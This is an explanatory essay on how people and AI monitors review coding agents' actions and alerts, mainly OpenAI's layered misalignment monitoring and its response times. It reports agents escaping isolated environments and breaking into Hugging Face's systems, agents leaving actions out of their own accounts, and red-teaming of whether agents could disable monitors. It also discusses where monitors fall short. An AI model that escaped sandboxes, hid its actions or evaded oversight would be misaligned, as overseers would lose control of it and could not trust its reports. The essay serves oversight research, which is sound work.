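Security teams review queues that are more like an auditor's. Software watches a company's computers and networks and raises alerts. Analysts close the harmless ones and pass the rest on for investigation. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied how these analysts use language models and found that the analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at. For example, an analyst might ask what an unfamiliar command does, check the answer against the manual, and still decide for themselves whether someone was attacking the company. But these requests do not show whether the answers helped analysts catch more attacks.

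Developers who supervise coding agents also have a queue to review, because an agent must ask permission before it acts outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI let a second agent answer most of these requests. According to the paper, some people had approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lacked expertise or were tired of reviewing, and others had avoided the requests by turning off the restrictions or writing rules that allowed too much.

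In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission. The second agent approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the first agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who had three requests to consider instead of 720.

Fewer requests should leave people more time and attention for each one. But a model has already rejected all three requests, so people start from its verdict, and nobody seems to have measured how well they judge such cases. Trębacz and colleagues tested the agent on invented dangerous actions, and it denied 90% of those in which a coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. They also compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, to check that it didn't block too much ordinary work. This second test measures agreement with users, who may have been wrong to approve some requests.

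### An investigation before a person sees the case

OpenAI also uses models to prepare cases for the people who respond to alerts. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes several layers of automated review followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes each layer.

A first model reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. The investigator checks what the original task was meant to test and reads the available transcripts, including those from before the monitored agent summarised its earlier work to save space. It then reconstructs the order of events, and can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

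For sensitive work, such as training runs and OpenAI's own use of Codex, a further layer compares the transcripts with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs, other records from the computers involved, and information about past incidents. The security investigator uses this comparison to decide whether to alert a person. In less sensitive work, the investigator can alert someone without it.

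Outside evidence is particularly useful because the agent did not write it. The traces that misled people in the Microsoft studies were largely the agent's own descriptions. An auditor could see from a network log whether an agent had contacted an outside server, even if the agent left this out of its description of the work.

An AI investigator could run the new version of the backup script on test data and list who could read the resulting archive, provided it identified the need for that check. No published experiment compares people who start from such a reconstruction with people who start from the raw records.

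OpenAI divides the investigators' work between security and alignment. Security investigators look for events that may need immediate action, such as an agent breaking into a system. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger, and alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns. An auditor who sees one case at a time would struggle to find these patterns, and might dismiss a shortened log as carelessness without knowing that there were forty like it.

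OpenAI also checks for cases that its first screening tool misses. In workloads that use this tool, it sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the tool did not flag. This resembles the random audit of unflagged actions described earlier, except that a model reads the sample first. If that model and the screening tool miss the same kind of harm, the sample will not reveal it.

OpenAI does not routinely send cases from customers' use of its models to its own reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. The auditor may therefore know the task well but have little experience of judging agents.

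### How quickly people respond

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed internal coding sessions within 30 minutes after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by August the company had added automated investigators and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. By October, high-priority security alerts typically reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert.

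During a training run in September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen its security, resuming on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

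The three minutes are the time until a person started looking, not including the review itself. One case cannot show how often people reach the right conclusion, and this one may have been easier than most, because whether a model has reached the internet is a factual question that network records can help to answer. Deciding whether a researcher's odd choice of method was sabotage is much harder.

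A fast alert can give people time to review an incident carefully. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its improved monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the point where they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that this was the company's own reconstruction and that no independent check has been published.

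If the replay is accurate, someone could have spent 90 minutes on an audit and 45 minutes on a report, as in the sabotage study, and still had more than a day to act. Some critical alerts can also pause the affected work automatically while people investigate. The auditor then has less reason to accept the first plausible explanation, but a false alarm also delays the paused work.

The account of Anthropic's August risk report reports roughly 50 manual reviews a week. This figure measures how many runs people examined, but not how long a harmful run would wait for review. A team could review every case thoroughly but too late to stop the harm, or respond within minutes but misjudge most cases.

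Outside reviewers have mostly examined parts of the process other than how well people judge the flags they get. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research, had three weeks' access to OpenAI's code and monitor instructions and interviewed about a dozen staff. They focused on what share of agents' work the monitors covered and whether agents could disable the monitoring.

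AI companies publish few figures on the accuracy of their human reviewers. They could track an equivalent of interval cancers by counting harmful actions that an auditor cleared but that were discovered later, through an outage, a customer's complaint or a stronger model's review of old traces. The count would be too low, because some sabotage never causes a visible failure. For example, a corrupted study may only leave everyone believing the wrong result. Still, each case would show what the auditor and the aid both missed.

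### Reading the records of an incident

After a serious incident, investigators have to find out what the agents did, but the records can be far too long for people to read. According to METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person about 29 working weeks. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher on the incident as saying that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

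An investigator has an advantage over an auditor because they already know that something harmful happened. A model can search for the first message about escaping, or for every use of a stolen password, and the investigator can read the passages it finds. If the model returns a harmless message by mistake, the investigator loses a minute. Knowing about the damage also helps the investigator notice what the model missed. If the records show that agents used a password but the model found no sign of how they got it, the investigator knows that evidence is missing and where to look.

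Side events are easier to miss. If an agent also copied data unrelated to the main attack, a complete explanation of the break-in would give nobody a reason to look for the copying. OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. Outsiders are most likely to find a side event if they search the original records themselves, because an accurate summary of the attack could omit it.
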